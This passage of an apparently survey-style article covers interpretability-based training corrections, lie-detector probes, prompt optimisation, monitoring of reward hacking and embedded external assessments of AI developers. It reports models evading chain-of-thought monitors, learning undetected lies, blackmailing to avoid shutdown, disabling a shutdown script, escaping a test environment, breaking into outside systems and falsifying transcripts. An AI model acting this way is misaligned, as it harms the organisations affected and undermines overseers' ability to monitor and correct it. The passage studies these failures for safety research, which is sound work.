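The narrower problems in Dolci were harder to fix. The team tried to reduce invented links, flattery about nonsensical physics, the fan fiction about dead fish and the model's ability to recognise benchmarks. The best intervention for each reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and the model still invented more links than it had before preference training.

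Each of these behaviours combines a kind of prompt with a kind of answer. A developer may have a direction for sycophancy and another for physics, but that doesn't provide one for being sycophantic about physics. Correcting sycophancy everywhere didn't help much either. The model was already highly sycophantic before preference training, and the preference data contained few other clear examples. Increasing λ only brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before preference training, and increasing it further reduced general ability.

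Encouraging a trait was easier. When the researchers used reward shaping to make the model more playful, its playfulness rose steadily with λ, and its general ability fell roughly in proportion.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations instead of adding it. For a concept with direction *v*, of length 1, the model uses

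h′ = h − (h · v) v

in place of each activation *h* during fine-tuning. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 1), then *h*′ is (3, 0). The training program can't lower the error by making the model rely more on *v*, because that part of the activation is always zero. It has to fit the data some other way. After fine-tuning, the developer stops removing the concept, and the model runs normally.

Casademunt and colleagues tried this on the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code causes. They used interpretability tools to find directions for the undesired concepts and left the training data unchanged. The method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on.

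A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, which probably helped. Removing one direction may not be enough when the model can fit the data only by learning the concept. Goodfire warns that a related method, which removes a concept's direction from the training update, eventually fails in that case because the model learns to represent the concept another way.

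### The risk of teaching a model to evade detection

Several of these corrections depend on a detector. Critics worry about training a model against one, which they call "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a developer lowers the reward whenever a probe detects deception. The model can then get more reward either by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the probe misses. In the second case, the developer still has a deceptive model and no longer has a working probe.

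In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. The model changed its reasoning to avoid triggering the monitor.

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argued for using interpretability in training anyway. It proposes breaking each training update into concepts and choosing which ones the model should learn. In its example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speak would ordinarily learn both the maths and the pirate speak. Goodfire used SAE features to show which concepts the update would affect, including some unrelated ones such as encouraging language. A developer could then keep the maths and discard the pirate speak, or have a language model make such choices from a written set of principles.

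Goodfire agrees that penalising a probe's output in the obvious way can teach a model to fool the probe. Its guiding principle is to give the model another way to fit the data instead of blocking something the data requires. Goodfire writes that algorithms exist for choosing among the concepts in an update, but its essay does not describe them.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argued that the method would be safe only if developers could correctly interpret every part of the update. Since they can't, the commenter argued, training pressure would move into the parts they don't understand. Another compared the proposal to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. The first objection is hard to dismiss, because SAEs leave out much of the information in a model's activations, and a model could learn an unwanted behaviour through what they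 leave out.

A reply on the Alignment Forum defended the research as a normal part of safety work but left open whether developers should ever use it on frontier models. Its author also thought that frontier developers were unlikely to adopt it soon because their training systems would be hard to modify. A commenter on LessWrong questioned this and suggested that it might be fairly simple to do in post-training.

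*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* takes a third position. It agrees with the critics about the straightforward version of this training for language models but supports the wider research programme, using the human brain as an example. People can feel good merely because they believe that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to beliefs as well as to external events.

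Some researchers want to reserve interpretability for auditing finished models, because a tool used in training no longer provides an independent check. Goodfire suggests using different tools for the two jobs, such as SAEs, which need little compute, during training and slower activation oracles or investigator agents afterwards, but acknowledges that this solution is hypothetical. Many interpretability tools also share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learns to evade one might become harder to read with another.

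### Do probes still work after training?

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to deal with its own false claims. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's answers and estimates which are false. When they flag a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and that score contributes to the reward. The team trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check facts. The team estimates that using the probes for rewards cost about $3,800 in computing over 300 training steps, compared with $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

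The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text that the model in training had written. The model in training could therefore raise its score only by writing something different, not by rearranging its own activations.

With the whole system running, the model produced 58% fewer hallucinated claims. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model itself becoming more accurate, while 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer, which reduced hallucinations in the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrected claims themselves. The improved model made about 63 factual claims per answer, the same as before, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims.

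The team then checked whether the reward probes also worked on the trained model's activations. They had the model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose the best one. The rate of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same whether the probes ran on the original model's activations or the trained model's. The comparison covered a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change the result.

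*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) created a harder test by rewarding undetected lies. Its dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a question, background information, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts the background. The lie detector was a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Simulated labellers gave the truth 1 point, a lie the detector missed 2 points, and a lie it caught −1. They therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

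The outcome depended heavily on the training method. In reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers to each prompt and can discover which lies earn a high reward. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning usually produced a model that lied in more than 85% of its answers. The share of deceptive answers was 93% with a detector that caught 57% of lies and 8% with one that caught 95%. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model trains on fixed pairs of answers and has less opportunity to find lies the detector misses.

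The penalty β also affected how often the model lied, as expected from the tilt formula. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a high β kept the model close to its honest starting point and pushed deception towards zero, while a low β led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. At the lowest values of β, the model answered every question with almost the same evasive template.

The detector remained partly useful, because many of the lies that evaded it still scored well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught some of these lies but also flagged more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and monitoring with tools that played no part in training.

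These two experiments show that training with a detector can work but can also produce the evasion critics fear. The results probably differ partly because Cundy and Gleave's labels rewarded undetected lies, while Prasad and colleagues did not deliberately reward false claims. Both experiments took their training scores from the original model's activations, so neither tests what happens when a developer penalises the activations of the model being trained. In that case, the model could also learn to hide a concept from the probe without changing its answers.

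### Testing a correction in other situations

Even a correction that uses no interpretability tools can fail if it only teaches a model to pass one test. Anthropic ran into this problem after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional workplace dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to correct the behavior.

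They first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that avoided the harmful action. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using added instructions about values such as honesty and respect for human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. These answers explained the ethical reasons for the choice more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With roughly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

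Training on another dataset, made up of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In the test, by contrast, Claude has to act for itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits.

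The same pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas resembling the test and almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. Yet in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. Anyone relying on the original test alone would have overestimated how well the correction had worked.

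It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. Claude had revised the advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that final revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so giving advice on ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself. But the revision may have improved the answers in several ways besides adding better reasons. Most of the experiments used two Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that this training would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

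A model's earlier training can also affect what it learns from a correction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. A developer who reuses a successful correction on a new model therefore has to test it again, including on situations the correction did not cover.

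## Training whose results are written down as text

Corrections like these leave their results in the model's weights, where someone still has to decode them. A developer can instead freeze the weights and let the system improve by changing a text that the model reads before each task. A reviewer can then read what the system has learned, delete a line, or restore an earlier version. Caleb Biddulph calls this "legible learning" in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*.

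Natural language autoencoders also pass information through text, but a false description doesn't change the model's behaviour. In legible learning, the text is part of the system, so a bad instruction can lower the system's score.

### Learning the prior

In 2020 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed "learning the prior", which means searching for a text that people find plausible and that also helps them predict the data. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), using photos of dogs as an example.

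All the huskies in the labelled photos are on snow, but some in the unlabelled photos are on grass. A neural network can fit the labelled photos equally well by recognising wolf-like dogs or by recognising white pixels in the lower half of the picture, but the white-pixel rule fails on grass. People would find that rule absurd even if they had never seen a husky.

The method looks for the text *z*, here a set of labelling instructions, with the highest value of

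log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(*z*) is how plausible people find the instructions. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is how likely they think label *y* is for photo *x* if they assume the instructions are right. Here are invented scores for 20 photos of huskies, with ten breeds to choose from:

| Instructions | Log prior | Log-probability of the 20 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −2.1 | −6.7 |
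| A husky is any dog in a picture with white at the bottom | −11.5 | −2.1 | −13.6 |
| A husky is a breed of dog | −0.1 | −46.1 | −46.2 |

The first two rules each give the right label a probability of 90%, but people consider the first a thousand times more plausible. The third is almost certainly true but doesn't help label the photos. The prior gives only limited protection, because if the rule about white pixels gave the right label a probability of 99%, it would overtake the first rule after 73 photos.

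Nobody could judge every candidate text by hand, so models trained to imitate people's judgements supply both terms during the search. People then use the instructions the search selects to label some of the new photos, including huskies on grass, and a final model trains on those labels. That model only has to imitate people on the kind of photo it will receive, because people have already made the step from snow to grass by applying the instructions.

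Barnes describes this as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching over long texts is hard because a program can't adjust a word by a tiny amount as it can a weight. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. It is probably easier to teach someone to recognize a breed with a few photos than with a description, and it is unclear what instructions would help a person understand protein folding.

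Barnes therefore also considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels, such as "dog ears". People would judge whether the labels fit the network's structure. A snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the training photos as a real husky detector, so people would have to notice that it doesn't use ears, tail or coat. Noticing this requires much of the understanding of networks that the text was meant to make unnecessary.

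### Reflective prompt optimisation

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a simpler version that already works. It leaves out the human prior and has a language model write the text, which is usually enough to keep the text readable.

GEPA starts with a short prompt and runs the model on a few training tasks. It records the model's reasoning, tool use and any feedback, such as compiler errors. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and revises the prompt. If the revised prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a separate validation set. It then chooses a prompt from the pool to revise next. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

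GEPA chooses which prompt to revise at random from those that score best on at least one validation task, in proportion to how many tasks each one leads. If one prompt leads on seven tasks and another on three, GEPA revises the second 30% of the time, even if its average score is lower. The search tends to get stuck if it always revises the prompt with the highest average score. That approach raised the average score on four benchmarks by 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for GEPA's.

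One of the starting prompts contained only an instruction to write a search query based on a question and a summary of the results of an earlier search. The final version includes guidance to search for whatever is still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A person can check advice like this in a few seconds.

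Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a common form of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 scored attempts per task, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Benchmark | Before | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
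| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of the six, but reinforcement learning did badly, adding less than four points on average. The comparison therefore supports the claim that GEPA learns a lot from few attempts more strongly than the claim that text can match anything training could achieve.

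Later results are mixed. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models. GEPA raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 82.8% to 90.4% for a Qwen model and from 85.2% to 90.8% for a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's gain came mainly from giving complete answers in the expected format, not from better maths. On a version of HotpotQA that supplies the documents, GEPA improved neither model, probably because both already did well with a one-line prompt.

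They also tested SkillOpt, which edits a file of written skills and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. Keeping the best of many candidates rewards luck. If none of *k* candidates is really better than the original, the best one will still appear to be better by roughly

(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where *n* is the number of validation tasks and σ measures how much the difference in score varies between tasks. For SkillOpt on MATH-500 with DeepSeek, *n* was 50, *k* was 20 and σ was 0.24, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 8 points. The observed gain was 6 points, and on new problems it shrank to 0.4. An optimised text can therefore contain sensible-looking rules that make no difference.

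### Reward hacks in plain English

If a reward is flawed, prompt optimisation can produce instructions to exploit it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used this to expose reward hacking. They ran the prompt optimiser GEPA and reinforcement learning on tasks with known reward flaws. In one task, the reward favours agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if earlier conversations show that the user trusts AI uncritically. In another, the model has to criticise its own answer, and a grader that reads the criticism may mark the answer down.

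One of the optimised prompts for the first task tells the model to sort users into sceptics and believers, then debunk the sceptics' ideas and validate the believers'. In their chain of thought, models trained with reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust. Across all three tasks, when a system hacked often, the prompt revealed the hack more reliably than the chain of thought did. Biddulph and Carroll had chosen hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which are the hardest to detect by reading the chain of thought. In most runs, they also told the language model that writes the prompts to look for hacks, because it seemed to avoid suggesting them.

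They then had another language model delete the instructions that described the hack. The systems hacked less and did better on the measure the researchers cared about, though they earned less of the flawed reward. The second model knew which hack to remove, but a single prompt is short enough for a person to check. If OpenAI had optimised a prompt using the reward behind its "Nerdy" personality, the prompt might have included an instruction to mention goblins.

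GEPA can also help describe what a model has already learned in its weights. Biddulph and Carroll gave answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning to the prompt writer, which wrote instructions that made the original model behave more like the trained one. The prompt writer didn't need the trained model's chain of thought.

### Rules learned from a user's corrections

People often have to repeat themselves to coding agents. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's corrections into written rules for later tasks. When a user objects to something, a language model decides whether the correction should apply after the current task, in what situations, and with what exceptions. It then adds a rule or revises an existing one.

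Where possible, TellOnce also prepares a check for the rule. A program can check simple rules, while a language model judges those that need interpretation. Before using a check, the system tests it on invented examples labelled by a separate language-model call. During later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send the work back for revision.

The checks matter because agents often ignore rules they have just read. In a preliminary test with six models and one user's past corrections, agents followed 31.6% of the user's preferences with no rules in the prompt, 55.0% with all the rules, and 70.1% with the relevant rules plus explicit criteria and a checker.

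For the main test, simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase. Zhou and colleagues then froze the rules and set new tasks. On ClawArena, a benchmark for agents whose information keeps changing, these are the shares of rounds in which the agent violated at least one preference:

| Model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
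| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

Someone who read Haiku's rules and assumed it followed them would have been wrong in most rounds. On travel planning, the rules alone cut violations to 14–17%, and TellOnce lowered them only slightly further, to 13–15%. Task scores hardly changed in either benchmark. Real users may give vaguer corrections than simulated users do, or change their minds more often.

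### When a text works for other reasons

A prompt, like training data, can change a model's behavior in ways that people reading it would not expect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt scattered trivia among the instructions, such as the fact that honey never spoils. A reviewer would probably have found the trivia odd but harmless, yet accuracy fell from 76% to 10% because the model ended most answers by copying the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling it in.

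Some of Biddulph and Carroll's edited prompts had a similar problem. Hacking fell but did not stop after the hacking instructions were removed, because the remaining advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

In other cases the instruction is clear but its effect on the score is misleading. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a judge model's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system became no more precise at identifying defects.

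More aggressive searches can produce prompts that aren't in ordinary language. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) studies unintelligible strings that affect a model much as a normal prompt does. Penalising odd phrasing or allowing only common English words did not make the optimised prompts match the originals any better. Biddulph reports no completely unreadable prompts from GEPA and expects none unless someone trains the prompt writer to produce them.

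One useful check is to give the text to a different model. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from something both models can use, which is more likely to be the prompts' plain meaning than a quirk of one model.

### What text can replace

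Text can replace training when the model already has the necessary skills and only needs to know how to apply them. This knowledge includes a user's preferences, a company's procedures, and lessons such as what to search for next. It fits in a few pages, and the developer can correct a mistake by editing a sentence.

Written instructions are a weaker substitute for reinforcement learning when a skill takes practice. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three tasks, no prompt matched reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model. Some dispositions may also be hard to change with instructions. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used the prompt optimizer GEPA to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions only when people would. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found no instruction better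 than the original.

A developer can use good prompts to train a model's weights, but some of the benefit may be lost. *P^2O* (2026) reports that when a stronger model wrote the prompts, training transferred only a fraction of the gain, because the prompts drew out reasoning that the model being trained could not yet produce by itself. Training also puts the result back in the weights, so the prompt no longer shows everything the model learned.

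Text is not a practical replacement for pretraining. A text that took up as much storage as a model with 8 billion two-byte weights would fill about 32,000 books, which would take 88 years to read at a book a day. Christiano and Barnes hoped that AI assistants could find the relevant passages, but then people would have to trust the assistants. Even short prompts accumulate useless instructions. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model repeatedly propose passages to cut, and could often shorten a prompt substantially without lowering its reward.

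An optimised prompt also does not reveal what the frozen model learned earlier. In a first version of the self-criticism task, the model rarely criticised its own answers, whatever the prompt said. It did not need to be told to hide its mistakes, so a reviewer would have found no sign of the problem in the optimised prompts.

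## How developers and outside assessors use these methods

Companies still train their most capable models with reinforcement learning, which stores what the model learns in its weights. During training, the model produces a transcript of each attempt at a task, with its reasoning, its actions and what happened. If training strengthens a bad habit, some transcripts probably show it, so developers can look for the habit while the model is still learning it.

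### Reviewing training transcripts

The obvious way to review so much text is to have another language model read it. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers used one to look for anything strange in transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, and found unusual displays of emotion and signs that Gemini had detected it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of training, evaluations and the company's own use of Claude. This monitoring is "offline", meaning that it reviews transcripts afterwards and doesn't block actions as they happen.

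Anthropic cites four lines of evidence in the same document to argue that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its assessment of the finished ones, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on evidence about the particular training processes. Anthropic is evidently less confident in its knowledge of what training taught the models than in its tests of the finished models.

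### Probes for reward hacking

In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* proposed monitoring training runs with probes. The paper first measured how common reward hacking is, and found it in 50–96% of attempts across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks. Its definition is broad and includes copying a solution from memory when the instructions ask the model to work the problem out, which is much milder than stealing an answer key.

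The researchers then looked for a direction in the models' activations that accompanies reward hacking. They took a difference of average activations on simple, synthetic examples of code, as researchers do for persona vectors. To learn what the direction represents, they searched internet text for the passages on which it is most active. One passage is about manufacturers designing computers to do well in speed tests. Another is about a program that had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding the information it would need later in a nearly invisible signal.

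Neither passage resembles a simple coding exercise, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general. It is weaker evidence that a model "knows" it is cheating, as Goodfire's title puts it, because the direction is also active when a model only reads about someone else's cheating. The probes might therefore flag an agent that is reviewing another agent's work for cheating, and a fair test would have to include transcripts of such reviews.

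Goodfire reports that the probes work well on data unlike their training examples and catch cases that a language model misses when reading the chain of thought. They also need far less computing, because they use activations the monitored model has already produced. A probe on an activation of 8,192 numbers needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a judge model with 30 billion weights needs about 30 billion. A developer could therefore run a probe on every transcript and use the judge only on those the probe flags.

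A probe's flags are more useful when the behaviour it detects is common. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest attempts. If half of all attempts are hacks, about 99% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are hacks, then in a million attempts it flags 9,000 hacks and 9,900 honest attempts, so more than half of its flags are wrong. A probe that works well on today's open models could become much less useful once developers have removed most of the hacking.

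Developers can respond to a probe's flag by pausing the run or by fixing a task that can't be solved honestly. Either response puts less pressure on the model to evade the probe than using the probe's score as a reward would. Developers could also use the flags to find which tasks are teaching the model to cheat, which is more useful than a count of bad transcripts.

### Investigating an incident

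In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the evidence available to the outside investigators, who came from METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

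Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none. He concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody examined the model's internals. A developer can often recover activations later by running a saved transcript through the same weights, but only if the model is still available and the transcript is genuine. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These falsifications were small, but METR couldn't rule out more convincing ones that it had missed.

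On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

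The scan worked because internet access leaves recognisable text, but it doesn't explain why the models acted as they did. In all four cases, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, takes the simple view that the model believed what it had been told. It might also have noticed evidence that the systems were real and explained it away. Clearer instructions and a properly isolated test might be enough in the first case, but the second might require retraining.

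The company's early diagnosis was closer to the second. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That diagnosis also covers a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which a false belief about having no internet connection can't explain, because the evaluators had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

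Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into these investigations. Lindsey writes that the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced the decision. The team is also expected to explain the causes in a way the public can follow, so it must do more than list the active features.

Even that list can be unmanageable. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that researchers usually start with a worrying transcript and look for important SAE features in it. If 100 features are active on each of 500 tokens, they have 50,000 feature activations to interpret, many of them about syntax or word choice. Kevin Der and colleagues tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages, which would leave 100 feature activations to interpret in this example.

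They tested the idea on a small Qwen model. When an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model rated the averaged features the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which preserve more of the exact wording. An investigator might use the averaged features to find the important turn and the ordinary ones to study it. The team presents these results as preliminary.

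### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Researchers can still often explain a model's behaviour by reading what it writes. Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need the more elaborate methods they had planned as a fallback.

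Monitoring written reasoning might also have limited the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitor wasn't running at the time, but the company's report, which Henry quotes, states that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may work less well with later models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan an action without writing the plan down, a text monitor may have nothing to find. White-box monitoring doesn't depend on a written plan, but it misses other things and can flag a thought about cheating as an intention to cheat.

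The companies that make commercial models do most of the white-box work on them, as Anthropic did when it audited Claude Opus 4.6, and outsiders have had little chance to repeat that work.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what they agreed.

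| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and some staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find faults and improve alignment | Model internals, through its own software |
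| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, transcripts, selected tests and safety arguments |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to a study of what models learn in training. Its team of six has four months to investigate questions that include whether training rewarded models for undermining oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Apollo and OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for. With access to checkpoints and training records, Apollo could look for when a similar shift begins and which tasks reward it.

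METR can choose its own priorities within the run it is examining and refine its searches and experiments as it goes. It is looking especially for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Searching for real failures tests those monitors better than planting behaviours would, although nobody will know how many failures METR also missed.

Only Goodfire's assignment centers on model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. None of this makes Goodfire's results less useful to OpenAI, but it means the public may learn least from the assessor that most closely examines what training does inside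 a model.

### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI's earlier rules were stricter. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it wanted to protect confidential information and check that the facts were right.

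Apollo now plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

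Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights, with one large exception: Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will examine at least one. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is taking no payment for the six-week pilot. It will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined.

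The exception matters because the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found a similar fault in such a model, it would tell the committee but not the public.

The principles OpenAI published in September also include a period for fixing problems before assessors' findings become public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because early publication can help attackers. The case for a delay is weaker when assessors find that a model already in use misleads people, since users could protect themselves if they knew.

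### Complaints about access

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says it isn't getting anything comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several critics, including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, who she argues tell outsiders what the outsiders have overlooked. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

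Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He thinks auditors hired to do a specific job can't achieve the purpose of embedded auditing, and that OpenAI is quietly withdrawing an "awkward overpromise".

OpenAI replies that the industry doesn't have standards for embedded assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the access is deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for timely safety claims.

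Both positions have merit. Checkpoints and transcripts are probably more useful than Slack for answering a defined question, such as whether a particular run rewarded cheating. But in the goblin case or the OLMo 2 case, an outsider might not have known what to ask for, and a conversation with the person who noticed something odd could save weeks of searching. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge.

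### How much of a model can anyone read?

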